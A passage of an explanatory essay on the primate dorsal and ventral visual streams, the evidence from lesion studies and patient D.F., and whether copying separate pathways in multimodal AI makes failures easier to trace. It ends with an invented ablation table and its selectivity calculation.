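# The dorsal and ventral visual streams as a model for modular multimodal AI, and whether separate pathways make failures easier to trace

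## The two visual pathways and the argument drawn from them

The two-streams hypothesis holds that, in humans and other primates, visual information leaves the first visual area of the cortex by two main routes. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, and supports object recognition. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe, higher up and towards the back, where it processes location and motion and helps guide action. The neuroscientists Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed the model in 1982, and their labels for the two streams, "what" and "where", are still in use.

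Some designers of multimodal AI (systems that handle more than one kind of input, such as images and text) cite the hypothesis as a reason to build separate parts for recognising things and for placing them in space. They often also hope that separate parts will make it easier to trace a wrong answer to one of them and fix it. But evidence that separation improves performance may be of little use in judging whether it makes repair easier, and vice versa.

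### From the eye to the two streams

Vision starts in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Its output cells send signals along the optic nerve. *Visual system architecture* (Winawer, 2015) reports that in macaque monkeys about ninety per cent of the nerve's fibres end in the lateral geniculate nuclei, two relay stations deep in the brain. Other fibres go to evolutionarily older structures such as the superior colliculus, which helps point the eyes and head at things. The relay stations pass their signals to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Older papers call V1 the striate cortex.

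*‘What’ and ‘where’ in the human brain* (Ungerleider and Haxby, 1994) reports that V1 is the first of at least thirty visual areas in monkeys, which together take up about half of the cortex. Along the ventral stream, cells respond to increasingly complex features. Many V1 cells respond to small local features, some cells in area V4 respond only when a shape stands out from its background in colour or form, and cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond to the overall shape of an object, a few of them to faces. Responses to motion become more complex in a similar way along the dorsal stream. Cells in area MT respond to the overall direction in which a pattern moves, and cells further along respond to rotation, or to the way an image expands as an object approaches. Almost every forward connection is paired with a return connection, which the usual textbook drawing of two arrows omits.

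### What versus where

In the 1960s Gerald Schneider found that hamsters with damage to the superior colliculus had trouble orienting towards things, while hamsters with damage to the visual cortex had trouble recognising patterns. Ungerleider and Mishkin later kept this division between locating and identifying but placed both functions in the cortex.

Much of their evidence came from lesions, which are areas of brain damage caused by injury, illness or surgery. Researchers study a lesion by looking for what the animal or patient can no longer do. *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways* (Baker and Kravitz, 2024) describes the critical comparison, which used two tasks. In the landmark task, a monkey faced two covered food wells and got a reward for choosing the one closer to an object. In the object discrimination task, the monkey had to choose between two objects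 that looked different. Parietal lesions impaired performance on the landmark task, and temporal lesions impaired performance on object discrimination.

This pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, while damage to region B does the reverse. Researchers want both halves because the temporal result alone, impaired object discrimination, might only mean that this task is harder and so the first to be affected by any brain damage. The parietal result makes that explanation much less plausible, because parietal lesions impair the other task instead. Ungerleider and Haxby cite a similar dissociation in two men. The one with ventral damage had trouble perceiving faces in camouflaging shadow, and the one with dorsal damage had trouble learning a maze with a stylus.

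Further operations showed that both routes start from V1. Experimenters removed V1 in one hemisphere and the temporal or parietal area in the other, so visual signals could reach the remaining temporal or parietal area only by crossing between the hemispheres. They then cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that carries those signals across. The deficits that followed had to come from the cut connection, since the experimenters had removed no further visual area.

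### Perception versus action

About a decade later, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner accepted the two streams but disputed what the dorsal one was for. In *One brain*, a plain-language history, Goodale and Milner (2006) trace the change to two findings that came together in 1990. One was their own work with a brain-damaged patient, D.F., who could not report the angle of a slot but could post a card through it. The other came from Hideo Sakata's group in Japan, who had recorded from neurons in the monkey's dorsal stream that fire when the animal grasps something. Many of those neurons were sensitive to the object's shape and size, and a pathway that dealt only with "where" would have little need for information about shape.

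In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), Goodale and Milner proposed that the brain may compute one description of an object for recognising it and another, independently, for shaping the hand to pick it up. The ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream serves action. In an earlier paper with two colleagues, they had distinguished the systems by "the different uses to which vision can be put".

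Milner and Goodale (2008), in *Two visual systems re-viewed*, use the example of picking up a coffee cup. The ventral stream identifies the cup and lets the person plan to pick it up, perhaps to take a sip or put it in the sink. The dorsal stream uses the cup's current size, shape and position relative to the hand to control the reach and grip. Both streams therefore process the structure and location of objects, but they differ in where their output goes. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, notes that the dorsal stream has direct connections to structures that control the eyes and limbs, whereas the ventral stream has few or none and connects instead with regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

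Ungerleider and Haxby replied that the original model had always included visually guided reaching, and that D.F.'s brain damage was too diffuse to show which regions were responsible. They also cited a review of 67 patients with parietal lesions who had trouble judging lengths, distances, orientations and positions. A fault in movement control would not explain these perceptual problems.

Sheth and Young (2016), in *Two Visual Pathways in Primates Based on Sampling of Space*, argue against merging the two versions, because some results fit one and not the other, even though a hand has to locate a cup to grasp it. They also note that the first version rests largely on lesions in monkeys and the second on case studies of human patients. The results from the 67 patients are hard to explain if the dorsal stream only controls movement, and the responses of Sakata's neurons are equally hard to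 explain if it only registers location.

### Why the difference matters to a designer

*What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* (Freud, Behrmann and Snow, 2020) contrasts the 1982 version of the two-pathway model, which divides vision by the type of incoming information, with the 1992 version, which divides it by what the output is used for.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to clear a table. If she follows "what versus where", one part of the robot's software identifies each item and its shape, colour and size, and the other computes its position and motion. Only one part computes each property, and a later stage has to combine the results so that the label "cup" goes with the cup's position. If she follows "perception versus action", both parts compute size, shape and position. One part sends them to the software that describes the scene and makes plans, and the other sends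 them to the gripper's controller.

The choice affects how an engineer traces a fault. If the gripper opens too wide for the cup, under the first plan she can check whether the robot's single estimate of the cup's size was wrong. Under the second, the robot has two estimates, so it could report the right size in words while the gripper used a wrong one. Checking the description would not show her whether the gripper's estimate was right.

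For a system that only answers questions in text, the second version hardly supports a split, and only the older version gives the designer two streams to copy. On Milner and Goodale's account, the ventral stream represents both objects and the spatial relations between them, so that people can think about the scene. "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" would then be a question for the ventral stream, and a model that never moves anything would have no obvious need for a dorsal stream.

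AI papers sometimes mix different versions of the two-stream account. *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) describes a network with a "what" stream and a "where" stream and cites Goodale and Milner's 1992 paper for the biology, although Goodale and Milner wrote that paper to replace the "where" description. *ReGraph* (2026) describes a network whose two streams receive different input. The ventral stream gets 3 video frames in colour, each cut into a 28 × 28 grid, and the dorsal stream gets 12 frames in grey, each cut into a 14 × 14 grid. Each stream handles 2,352 pieces of video, but the ventral stream gets more spatial detail and the dorsal stream gets finer timing. The design imitates two classes of cell early in the visual system, one suited to fine coloured detail and the other to fast, coarse, colourless change. The imitation is loose, since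 Ungerleider and Haxby had already reported in 1994 that the ventral stream receives signals from both classes.

### How a vision-language model works

Most current systems that answer questions about pictures are vision-language models without such streams. They usually join a vision encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. The encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and the connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses.

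*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 converts an image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Gemma 3's encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, and produces a vector for each. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, and the connector converts the remaining 256 vectors into tokens. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on medical reports, calls image tokens "visual words", which fairly describes how the language model handles them.

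The visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question then form one sequence, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention. For every token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is, mixes the earlier tokens' contents in proportion to their relevance, and adds the mixture to the token's own vector. The vector for the word "cup" in a question can thus pick up content from the patches that show a cup. The layer then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical and notes that visual and text tokens go through the same layers.

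So the visible boundary in such a model lies between vision and language. The same 256 visual tokens have to carry all the visual information the language model uses to work out what an object is and where it is.

Even that boundary is less firm than it looks in a diagram. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a short first stage in which the developers trained only the connector and froze everything else. They then trained all the parts together, on about a trillion tokens in the next stage alone. In this joint training, the parts learn from one final objective and adapt to each other. Visual information also enters the language model at several points, because Qwen3-VL adds features from three depths of the encoder to the language model's first three layers, a technique adapted from an earlier method called DeepStack.

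Some newer models start joint training earlier. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), Kimi K3's developers trained its vision encoder from scratch to predict the next token. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown and Hoang, 2026) compared the options under controlled conditions. An encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. A model with no encoder did worse at visual understanding, even with a larger language model to make up for the missing parameters. But vision-only modules inside the early layers of the language model did about as well as an encoder in front of it. Reserving capacity for vision seems to help, but that capacity does not seem to need to come before the language model. The experiment tested the split between vision and language, so it does not settle whether vision itself should have separate "what" and "where" parts.

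The engineering counterpart to a lesion is an ablation, in which engineers remove or disable part of a network to see what it can no longer do. They also use the word for comparisons between versions of a model with and without some component, and the results are often mixed. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares versions with and without DeepStack on ten scores. The version without it did worse on five, better on four and the same on one, and the developers left DeepStack out. A double dissociation would require two components, where removing the first impaired one ability but not another, and removing the second did the reverse.

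### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument from the brain to more traceable machines runs as follows.

1. The brain handles recognition and spatial processing in largely separate pathways.
2. It does so because the split helps the computation.
3. Multimodal AI faces the same problem and gains from the same split.
4. Parts split in this way err independently enough for most failures to have one source.
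5. An observer can find that source.

Premises 1 to 3 concern design and are meant to show that a system with separate parts will work better. The second does not follow from the first, because the brain could have separate pathways for some other reason, such as the lack of space that Sheth and Young describe. If every area in a brain of N areas were connected directly to every other, the number of connections would grow with the square of N, and a large brain has no room for that many. Areas must therefore connect selectively, which produces pathways. A designer without that constraint would have less reason to copy the result. However, Ungerleider and Haxby mention early neural-network simulations that suggested separate pathways have a computational advantage. The third premise could be true even if the first two were false, since engineers can build a system with separate pathways and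 measure the effect.

Premises 4 and 5 concern diagnosis. Here, an error is a wrong output from one part, and a failure is a wrong answer or action by the whole system. If the table-clearing robot mistakes a bowl for a cup but locates it correctly, the failure has one source. In poor light, both parts may err at once. Even a failure with one source is hard to trace if an engineer cannot tell what each part should have produced, and this is difficult to tell when the parts exchange long lists of numbers.

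Lesion studies help less with diagnosis than they seem to. In the monkey experiments, researchers damaged a known part of the brain and looked for the symptoms. Someone with a faulty robot starts with the symptom and must work back to the cause, and several faults may produce the same symptom.

Either group of premises could hold without the other. Two streams might make a system more accurate because each learned during joint training to compensate for the other's weaknesses, but it would then be hard to judge either stream's output right or wrong by itself. Conversely, a company might split its software into a stage that lists objects and a stage that lists coordinates, and accept some loss of accuracy because its engineers can check both lists against the photograph. Its reason for the split would not depend on the first three premises or on any view about the brain.

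## How separate the two pathways are in the brain

The first premise is that the brain handles recognition and spatial processing in largely separate pathways. Researchers based this view first on lesions in monkeys and then on a handful of human patients. Most still accept that the two streams differ, but they disagree about how much, and the most famous patient's case is less clear-cut than it seemed in 1990.

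### Lesions in monkeys

In 1972 Mishkin still thought that spatial vision in primates might depend on the superior colliculus, as Schneider's work with hamsters suggested. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* (MacNeil and Enns, 2024), he dropped the idea when he found that monkeys with a damaged or missing colliculus could still make spatial judgements. He and Ungerleider then turned to the parietal cortex. In one of the experiments that persuaded them, macaques had lesions of varying size in three parts of the parietal cortex, on both sides of the brain. The monkeys got worse at judging distances but not at telling patterns apart, and those with larger lesions judged distances less well. This link with lesion size makes it unlikely that the deficit was a side effect of surgery, and suggests that all three parts contributed to the ability.

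Together with the landmark and object discrimination results, this is good evidence that the two regions have different functions, but weaker evidence about what those functions are. Sheth and Young point out that after parietal damage on one side, a monkey reaches less accurately with the opposite hand than with the hand on the same side. If the monkey had only lost track of where the target was, both hands should be equally inaccurate.

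Later lesion studies also undermined the idea that each stream is a chain of stages. Baker and Kravitz discuss TEO and TE, neighbouring areas near the end of the ventral stream, with TE further forward. TE neurons keep most of their selectivity after extensive damage to TEO and to V4, the area before TEO, and a recent study found that lesions of TE impair recognition while lesions of TEO do not. In a strict chain, TE would get its information through TEO, so damage to TEO would ruin recognition too. Signals evidently reach TE by other routes.

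### Patient D.F. and the mirror case

*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes a woman known as D.F., who nearly died in 1988, aged 34, from carbon monoxide leaking from a badly vented water heater. Afterwards she could no longer recognise common objects or even her husband by sight. She still saw colours and textures fairly well, but she could not identify the simplest geometric figures, a condition called visual form agnosia.

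The slot experiment used an upright disc with a large slot set at random angles. Milner recounts that when D.F. put her hand or a card through the slot, video showed her hand turning the right way as soon as she started to reach. She had trouble reporting the angle in words, and she also failed to match it by tilting a card without reaching, so her difficulty was not only verbal.

D.F. showed the same contrast with blocks that differed in width but had the same surface area, weight, texture and colour. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them was unrelated to its actual width, but when she reached for the block to pick it up, they opened in proportion to its width well before they touched it.

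Optic ataxia has been proposed as the opposite of D.F.'s deficit. People with this condition have trouble reaching for or grasping things under visual guidance after damage to the parietal lobe. Goodale and colleagues compared D.F. with R.V., a patient with optic ataxia and parietal damage on both sides, using smooth, flat shapes like pebbles. D.F. could not tell the shapes apart, but she put her finger and thumb on points that gave a stable grip. R.V. could readily tell them apart, but she placed her fingers badly and the shapes often slipped from her grasp.

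Goodale and Milner read the pair as a double dissociation, because R.V. showed the reverse of D.F.'s pattern with the same objects. (Whether a double dissociation proves that there are two modules is a further question.)

D.F.'s actions were not quite normal, however. Himmelbach and colleagues later compared her earlier results with those of 20 new controls of her age. She was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card, and her grip points on the pebble shapes were also worse. When Whitwell and colleagues pooled several studies, they found a modest deficit in her grip on the blocks as well. They argue that the dissociation still holds in a weaker form, in which a patient does worse than normal on both tasks but far worse on one. D.F. easily meets that standard, since her estimates of width stayed at chance over two decades of testing.

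Thomas Schenk argued that when grasping, D.F. normally makes up for poor vision with what she has learned from touching the blocks on earlier trials. When he used a mirror to make a block appear where there was nothing to touch, her grip no longer varied with its width. Whitwell and colleagues reply that grasping at empty space is a pantomime, which depends on a conscious percept of the object, and D.F. never had one. Healthy people's grips also change in the mirror task and become more like their deliberate estimates of width. D.F. fails in the same way if she has to wait two seconds after an object disappears before pretending to pick it up, while healthy people can still do this after thirty. The reply is plausible, but MacNeil and Enns describe a growing view that both streams influence pantomimes. If that is right, a failed pantomime is harder to attribute to one stream.

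### Is D.F.'s dorsal stream intact?

Carbon monoxide poisoning tends to cause diffuse damage, as it did in D.F. She has lost LOC, a ventral area that responds to the shape of objects, on both sides of her brain. Scans show that her dorsal stream is affected too, with damage where her parietal and occipital lobes meet and thin grey matter towards the back of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe.

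Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, tested whether this dorsal damage affects what she can do. D.F., then 58, and nine women of similar age pointed at red dots on a touch screen. The dots appeared 6.2, 12.3 or 18.4 degrees from the centre (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees) and vanished when the women lifted their finger to point. The women could look wherever they liked in one condition, but in the other they had to keep their eyes on a central cross, so that the dots fell in peripheral vision.

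When D.F. could look at the dots, she was as accurate as the other women in all but one condition, which involved a part of the visual field where she is partly blind. When she had to look at the cross, she did much worse than the others at the two larger distances, with either hand and on either side. Hesse and colleagues note that optic ataxia from damage to both hemispheres produces this pattern. If D.F. has optic ataxia herself, she can hardly be used as an example of the opposite deficit.

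Hesse and Schenk (2013) had already reported the same pattern in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* but drawn a different conclusion. Optic ataxia from damage to one hemisphere usually affects one hand or one side of the visual field more than the other. D.F. showed no such difference, so they suggested that her ventral damage was responsible. The symptom alone was not enough to identify the stream responsible. New scans then revealed thinning in both hemispheres, which made damage to both dorsal streams the more likely cause, although the 2014 paper does not completely rule out the ventral explanation.

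Whitwell and colleagues accept that D.F. has dorsal damage and that it probably explains her poor pointing. But they think one network in the parietal lobe may guide reaches to things a person is looking at, and another may guide reaches to things in peripheral vision. On this view, D.F. has lost part of the second network. The area most closely tied to grasping, AIP, still becomes active when she picks things up. Hesse and colleagues answer that her errors are as large as those of most well-documented patients with optic ataxia. They suggest that she can point accurately at something she is looking at because she can use the direction of her gaze to locate it.

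The activity in AIP makes it plausible that her dorsal stream guides her grasp, but activity during a task does not prove that the task depends on that area. Whitwell and colleagues' reply also raises a problem. If the parietal lobe contains several networks that damage can affect separately, a patient's dorsal stream may be only partly damaged, and "dorsal damage" no longer predicts one set of symptoms.

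Optic ataxia raises a similar problem. Sheth and Young note that almost all studies of the condition find central vision relatively unaffected, and that reaching errors grow as the target moves further from where the patient is looking. If the dorsal stream guided all visual action, patients with dorsal damage should also miss things they look at directly. Some do, as Whitwell and colleagues point out, but misreaching in the periphery is more common. Karnath and Perenin studied 16 patients with damage on one side of the brain, and all of them misreached for targets in the periphery on the opposite side.

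Sheth and Young therefore propose a different division, in which the ventral stream samples the centre of the visual field in fine detail and the dorsal stream samples nearly all of it more coarsely. They expect the streams' functions to differ as a result, but only by degree. Early monkey experiments offer some support. Baker and Kravitz report that lesions in different parts of V1 showed that the ventral pathway depends critically on central vision, while the dorsal pathway depends equally on central and peripheral vision.

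### Shape in the dorsal stream and space in the ventral

Neurons that respond to shape are common in the dorsal stream. Sheth and Young list several findings, including that parietal areas in humans respond to an object even when its appearance changes. Brain scans of anaesthetised monkeys showed responses to three-dimensional shape in several dorsal areas. These responses must be automatic, because the monkeys were not attending to anything or planning a grasp.

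Goodale and Milner's model already allows for such signals, so the dispute is over whether they also help people recognise things. A.F., a patient with dorsal damage and an intact ventral stream, recognises objects from ordinary angles but has trouble recognising them from unusual angles. On a strict reading of the two-stream model, he should have no trouble with unusual angles either.

Ayzenberg and Behrmann argued in *The where, what, and how of object recognition*, part of a 2023 exchange with Goodale and Milner, that the dorsal stream computes an object's global shape, meaning how its local features, such as curved edges, are arranged. Goodale and Milner objected that dorsal damage usually impairs action but leaves recognition intact, and cited R.V. as an example. Ayzenberg and Behrmann replied that R.V. could have told the pebble shapes apart by their local features. To test this, they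 gave the shapes to a simple artificial network that is sensitive to local features but does not represent global shape, and it readily separated the curved shapes from the straight-edged ones. They also cited a double dissociation that favours their view, in which patients with dorsal damage had trouble with the global aspects of objects and patients with ventral damage had trouble with the local ones.

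The network's success shows that R.V. could have managed without using global shape, but it doesn't establish that she did. D.F.'s behaviour suggests that the dorsal stream has limited ability to process complex shapes by itself. In a version of the posting task that Milner describes, she had to put a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole. She did this smoothly on about half the trials, and on the others she was nearly always wrong by about 90 degrees. She seemed to use the direction of one edge but be unable to combine it with the direction of the other. Milner suspects that parietal areas may be using signals from the ventral stream when they respond to more complex forms.

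*Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition* (Bertacco, Saviola and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the hypotheses and analyses in advance. Thirty-two healthy volunteers received pairs of magnetic pulses through the skull, one over V1 and the next over the intraparietal sulcus 9 milliseconds later. Ninety pairs over 15 minutes should strengthen the connection between the two areas, because neurons that repeatedly fire just before others come to influence them more. Afterwards, the volunteers' accuracy at judging global shape had risen from 74.9 to 77.2 per cent. In a control session with simultaneous pulses, it fell by about the same amount.

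This is some of the most direct evidence that the dorsal stream contributes to the perception of shape in healthy people, but the effect is small. Pulses 30 milliseconds apart did not give a significantly different result from pulses 9 milliseconds apart. The volunteers did not improve at judging local features, but the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant. Bertacco and colleagues included the local-feature task partly to rule out a general boost to attention, because the intraparietal sulcus is also involved in attention. They consider a true effect on shape perception more likely, but the planned analysis did not rule out the attention explanation.

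There is less evidence for spatial processing in the ventral stream, and much of it again comes from D.F. She can reach accurately for each of several items, but Milner reports that she has great difficulty perceiving where they are relative to one another. In another test, she had to pick up a transparent disc by putting two fingers and her thumb through three holes. She could not adjust the opening or angle of her hand to match the positions of the holes. Milner explains these results by proposing that relating three or more locations requires the ventral stream.

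D.F.'s trouble with spatial relations fits poorly with the original "what versus where" model, which assigns spatial relations to the dorsal stream. In monkeys, parietal lesions impair the landmark task, which tests the ability to judge one object's position relative to another. Both streams may contribute to such judgements. But D.F. also has parietal damage, which might partly explain her trouble, and Milner himself warns that her lesions are "less-than-clean".

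Baker and Kravitz criticise the old expectation that the brain would represent objects independently of their position. They point out that people tend to see particular things at particular places and sizes in the visual field, and they cite work on healthy brains in which responses to faces and bodies were strongest in the arrangements people commonly see.

### Moving faces and a third pathway

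A moving face is hard to assign to either stream because an observer uses its shape to recognize the person and its motion to judge what the person is feeling or looking at. In 2021 David Pitcher and Ungerleider proposed a third pathway for social perception. It runs from V1 through the motion area MT to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the temporal lobe.

Part of the evidence is that regions along this route respond differently from ventral ones. In a 2019 imaging study, *A functional dissociation of face-, body- and scene-selective brain areas*, the superior temporal sulcus responded differently to moving and still faces, while two face areas in the ventral stream showed no significant difference. Some earlier studies had found a difference in one of those ventral areas, mostly with computer-animated faces. According to *Multimodal processing in face-to-face interactions*,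 the sulcus also responds to movement on both sides of the visual field, whereas the ventral stream in each hemisphere favours the opposite side. In newer experiments discussed in *Face (e)motion and the third visual pathway* (Puce, 2025), Yan and colleagues used a generative model to make realistic moving expressions for each participant. They too linked the perception of emotion in moving faces to the third pathway.

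Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, looked for differences between the streams without deciding beforehand what each was for. They used brain scans of four people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs, and broke the responses in each stream into a small number of recurring patterns. In the ventral stream, different patterns were associated with faces, bodies, food, text and scenes. In the lateral stream, which roughly corresponds to the third pathway, they were associated with group interactions, hand actions, implied motion, scenes and the space within reach. The dorsal patterns were harder to interpret, but two of them were associated with scenes and implied motion, so scenes appeared in all three streams and implied motion in two.

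The analysis supports a real difference between the streams, though they overlap. It could not show how many streams there are, because Marvi and colleagues defined the three regions by anatomy before they began. They also acknowledge that still photographs were not a fair test of regions that deal with movement and action.

Other researchers have proposed different numbers of pathways. Baker and Kravitz mention proposals for a separate route through the lateral occipital cortex, for a lateral pathway concerned with actions, and for several dorsal and several ventral pathways. They doubt that recordings of brain activity can settle the number, because the streams' activity depends on what the person is doing. An anatomist could in principle define a pathway by how much more densely its areas connect with each other than with the rest of the brain, but researchers haven't agreed on a threshold,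 and much less is known about the wiring of the human brain than the monkey's.

### How the streams cooperate in a grasp

The two streams in the monkey brain have many connections through which they could interact. Sheth and Young cite macaque studies that found about two thirds of the possible connections between cortical areas. The strengths of these connections differ by a factor of up to 100,000, however, and the strongest tend to be between nearby areas. Baker and Kravitz still find it useful to speak of two pathways because connections within each are denser than connections between them. In 1992, Malcolm Young analysed a table of known connections and found the same two broad groups, without using any information about where the areas lie.

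MT does not belong clearly to either stream. Textbook diagrams often place it in the dorsal stream, but Young's analysis grouped it more closely with V1 and its neighbours than with either the parietal or the temporal areas. It sends motion information to both streams. In humans, a large fibre bundle, the vertical occipital fasciculus, also links the parietal cortex directly with the ventral side.

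Milner uses this exchange between the streams to explain how people pick things up. The dorsal stream can guide the reach and grip largely by itself when the object is simple and in plain view. But people need the ventral stream to recognise a cup and so know to take it by the handle. D.F., whose ventral stream is damaged, picks up tools and cutlery with a well-sized grip but in the wrong way for using them.

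The force of the grip also seems to depend on the ventral stream, because people have to learn how heavy different things are. Visual illusions that make an object look larger have little or no effect on how far people open their hand, but they change how hard people squeeze. The ventral stream also helps people judge depth with only one eye. D.F. tilts her hand correctly to grasp a slanted plaque when she uses both eyes but does much worse with one, because she cannot use perspective to judge the slant.

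When a person reaches for an object after the lights have gone out, the ventral stream has to supply a memory of it. Experimenters tested this in healthy people by using magnetic pulses to disturb one area at a time. Pulses over AIP, in the dorsal stream, disrupted both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses over LOC, in the ventral stream, disrupted only delayed ones. The ventral stream was evidently needed only after a delay, even though the object and the movement were much the same.

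Information also travels from the dorsal stream to the ventral stream. When researchers temporarily silenced a parietal area in monkeys, the inferior temporal cortex responded less to curved surfaces, and the monkeys got worse at telling such surfaces apart. D.F. did better than chance at saying whether a block was square or oblong if she was picking it up at the time. Milner says the original model had not predicted these effects, although it had always allowed for cooperation between the streams. He objects to the "surprisingly common view" that he and Goodale proposed two independent streams, and notes that they had long attributed D.F.'s failures to lost communication between the two.

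This makes some faults hard to trace to one stream. If a cup slips from someone's hand, the cause may be a wrong estimate of its width in the dorsal stream or too low an estimate of its weight in the ventral stream. A lesion in the ventral stream can also impair an action that the dorsal stream guides.

### What remains of the first premise

Recent descriptions of the streams are more cautious. *STSBench* (2026), a large dataset of recordings from the dorsal stream of monkeys watching natural videos, calls the visual circuits "functionally specialized, quasi-separable". *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, a 2026 review, reports that newer accounts keep the two-stream framework but emphasise graded specialisation and shared representations.

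How separate the streams appear also depends on the measure. Marvi and colleagues compared each stream with artificial networks trained on photographs. A standard method predicts brain responses from weighted combinations of a network's units, and by that method one network fitted the dorsal stream slightly better than the ventral (0.23 against 0.18). Their own method, which tests whether the strongest response patterns in network and brain group the same pictures together, gave 0.19 for the ventral stream and only 0.06 for the dorsal. Both streams may therefore contain much of the same information, even though their cells organise it differently.

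The most defensible version of premise 1 is that recognition depends more on the ventral stream, and that judging locations and guiding movements depend more on the dorsal stream, while both carry information about shape and space and constantly exchange it. This division is useful because parietal and temporal lesions have different effects in monkeys, and D.F. and R.V. differ sharply on the same objects, even after allowing for D.F.'s dorsal damage. But "largely separate" is too strong if it means that each stream works independently. Milner himself rejects that reading, and the experiments on delayed grasping and curved surfaces contradict it.

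## What specialised, modular and separable mean

In the first premise, "separate" can mean specialised, modular or separable. A part is specialised if it contributes much more to one ability than to others. It is modular if other parts have little influence on how it works, except through a limited interface (the information that one part passes to another). It is separable if someone can remove or replace it and the rest still works. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to, and the lesion studies provide evidence mainly about specialisation.

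The table-clearing robot can show each property without the other two. Suppose one part of its software finds the outlines of items. The robot relies on outlines almost entirely to recognise items, and somewhat less to locate them, because it needs to tell where one item ends and the next begins. Estimates from the rest of the software also continually change the outlines. If the outline-finding part breaks, the robot can't recognise anything or locate items well enough to pick them up. This part is specialised for recognition, but it is neither modular nor separable.

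The software that turns the camera's raw signal into an image is modular, because only the signal affects it and it outputs only the image. However, recognition and location need the image equally, and neither works without it. Two identical all-purpose vision networks that average their internal values with each other many times a second would be separable, because if one failed, the other would keep working. But neither would be specialised, and they wouldn't be modular because each would constantly change the other.

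### Marr, Simon and Fodor on modules

In *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) proposed a "principle of modular design", by which a large computation should consist of parts "as nearly independent of one another as the overall task allows". Otherwise, a small change in one place affects many others, which makes the process very hard to debug, and improving one part requires simultaneous compensating changes elsewhere. Marr thought this was as true for evolution as for a human designer, so he expected the brain to be modular too. The principle allows weak interactions between modules, as long as the overall organisation is modular "to a first approximation".

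His main evidence was an experiment by Bela Julesz on depth perception. Julesz made pairs of images out of random black and white squares, identical except that a square region in the middle of one was shifted sideways. Neither image contains a recognisable object, but when people view one image with each eye, they see a square floating above the background. The brain can therefore work out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images without first recognising anything.

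This shows that the process can work alone, but not that it does so in ordinary viewing. Shimon Ullman notes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that signals from higher visual areas seem to affect V1 more than Marr had suggested. Marr's modules include depth from two eyes, shape from shading and structure from motion, which all help work out the layout of surfaces. They don't correspond to "what" and "where", so Marr gives a designer a reason to divide up a vision system, but not to divide it into those two streams.

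Marr's allowance for weak interactions resembles the economist Herbert Simon's earlier idea of near decomposability. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples was a building whose rooms are well insulated from each other, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take far longer. An observer can therefore study each room by itself over a few minutes, but has to take the neighbouring rooms into account over a day.

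Whether parts of a trained network look modular also depends on the timescale. When a typical vision-language model answers a question, its vision encoder runs first and gets nothing back from the language model. During joint training, however, the two adapted to each other. The encoder can therefore look like a module during a single answer even though its output may be of little use to any other language model.

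The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard in 1983. As Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) explain in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, a module in Fodor's sense deals with one kind of input, is innate and hard-wired, develops in a characteristic way and does not rely on general-purpose processes. It is also "informationally encapsulated", which means it can access only some of the system's information. For example, in a visual illusion, two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, presumably because that knowledge does not reach the process that estimates length.

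No part of a trained network is innate, so none could be a module in Fodor's full sense. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice thought Fodor's criteria too rigid even for the study of brain damage. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that Max Coltheart's definition drops innateness, hard-wiring and encapsulation. Bullinaria also suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word "module". Of Fodor's criteria, encapsulation matters most for debugging, because it limits the places from which a fault can enter.

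### Reading an ablation table

Ablation, which means disabling a part, is the most direct way to find out how specialised that part is. Imagine engineers ask a robot 100 questions about what things are and 100 about where they are, then repeat both tests with only part A disabled, and again with only part B disabled. The table gives the number of correct answers in this invented case.

| Version | Recognition | Location | Selectivity of the missing part |
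|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 | – |
| Without part A | 50 | 85 | 0.78 |
| Without part B | 82 | 45 | 0.70 |

The engineers calculate a part's selectivity by taking the drop in the ability it is supposed to serve, subtracting the drop in the other ability, and dividing by the sum of the two drops. Removing A lowers recognition by 40 points and location by 5, so its selectivity is (40 − 5) / (40 + 5) = 0.78. Removing B lowers location by 45 points and recognition by 8, so its selectivity is (45 − 8) / (45 + 8) = 0.70. A part would score 1 if removing it harmed only the ability it is supposed to serve, and 0 if removing it harmed both equally.

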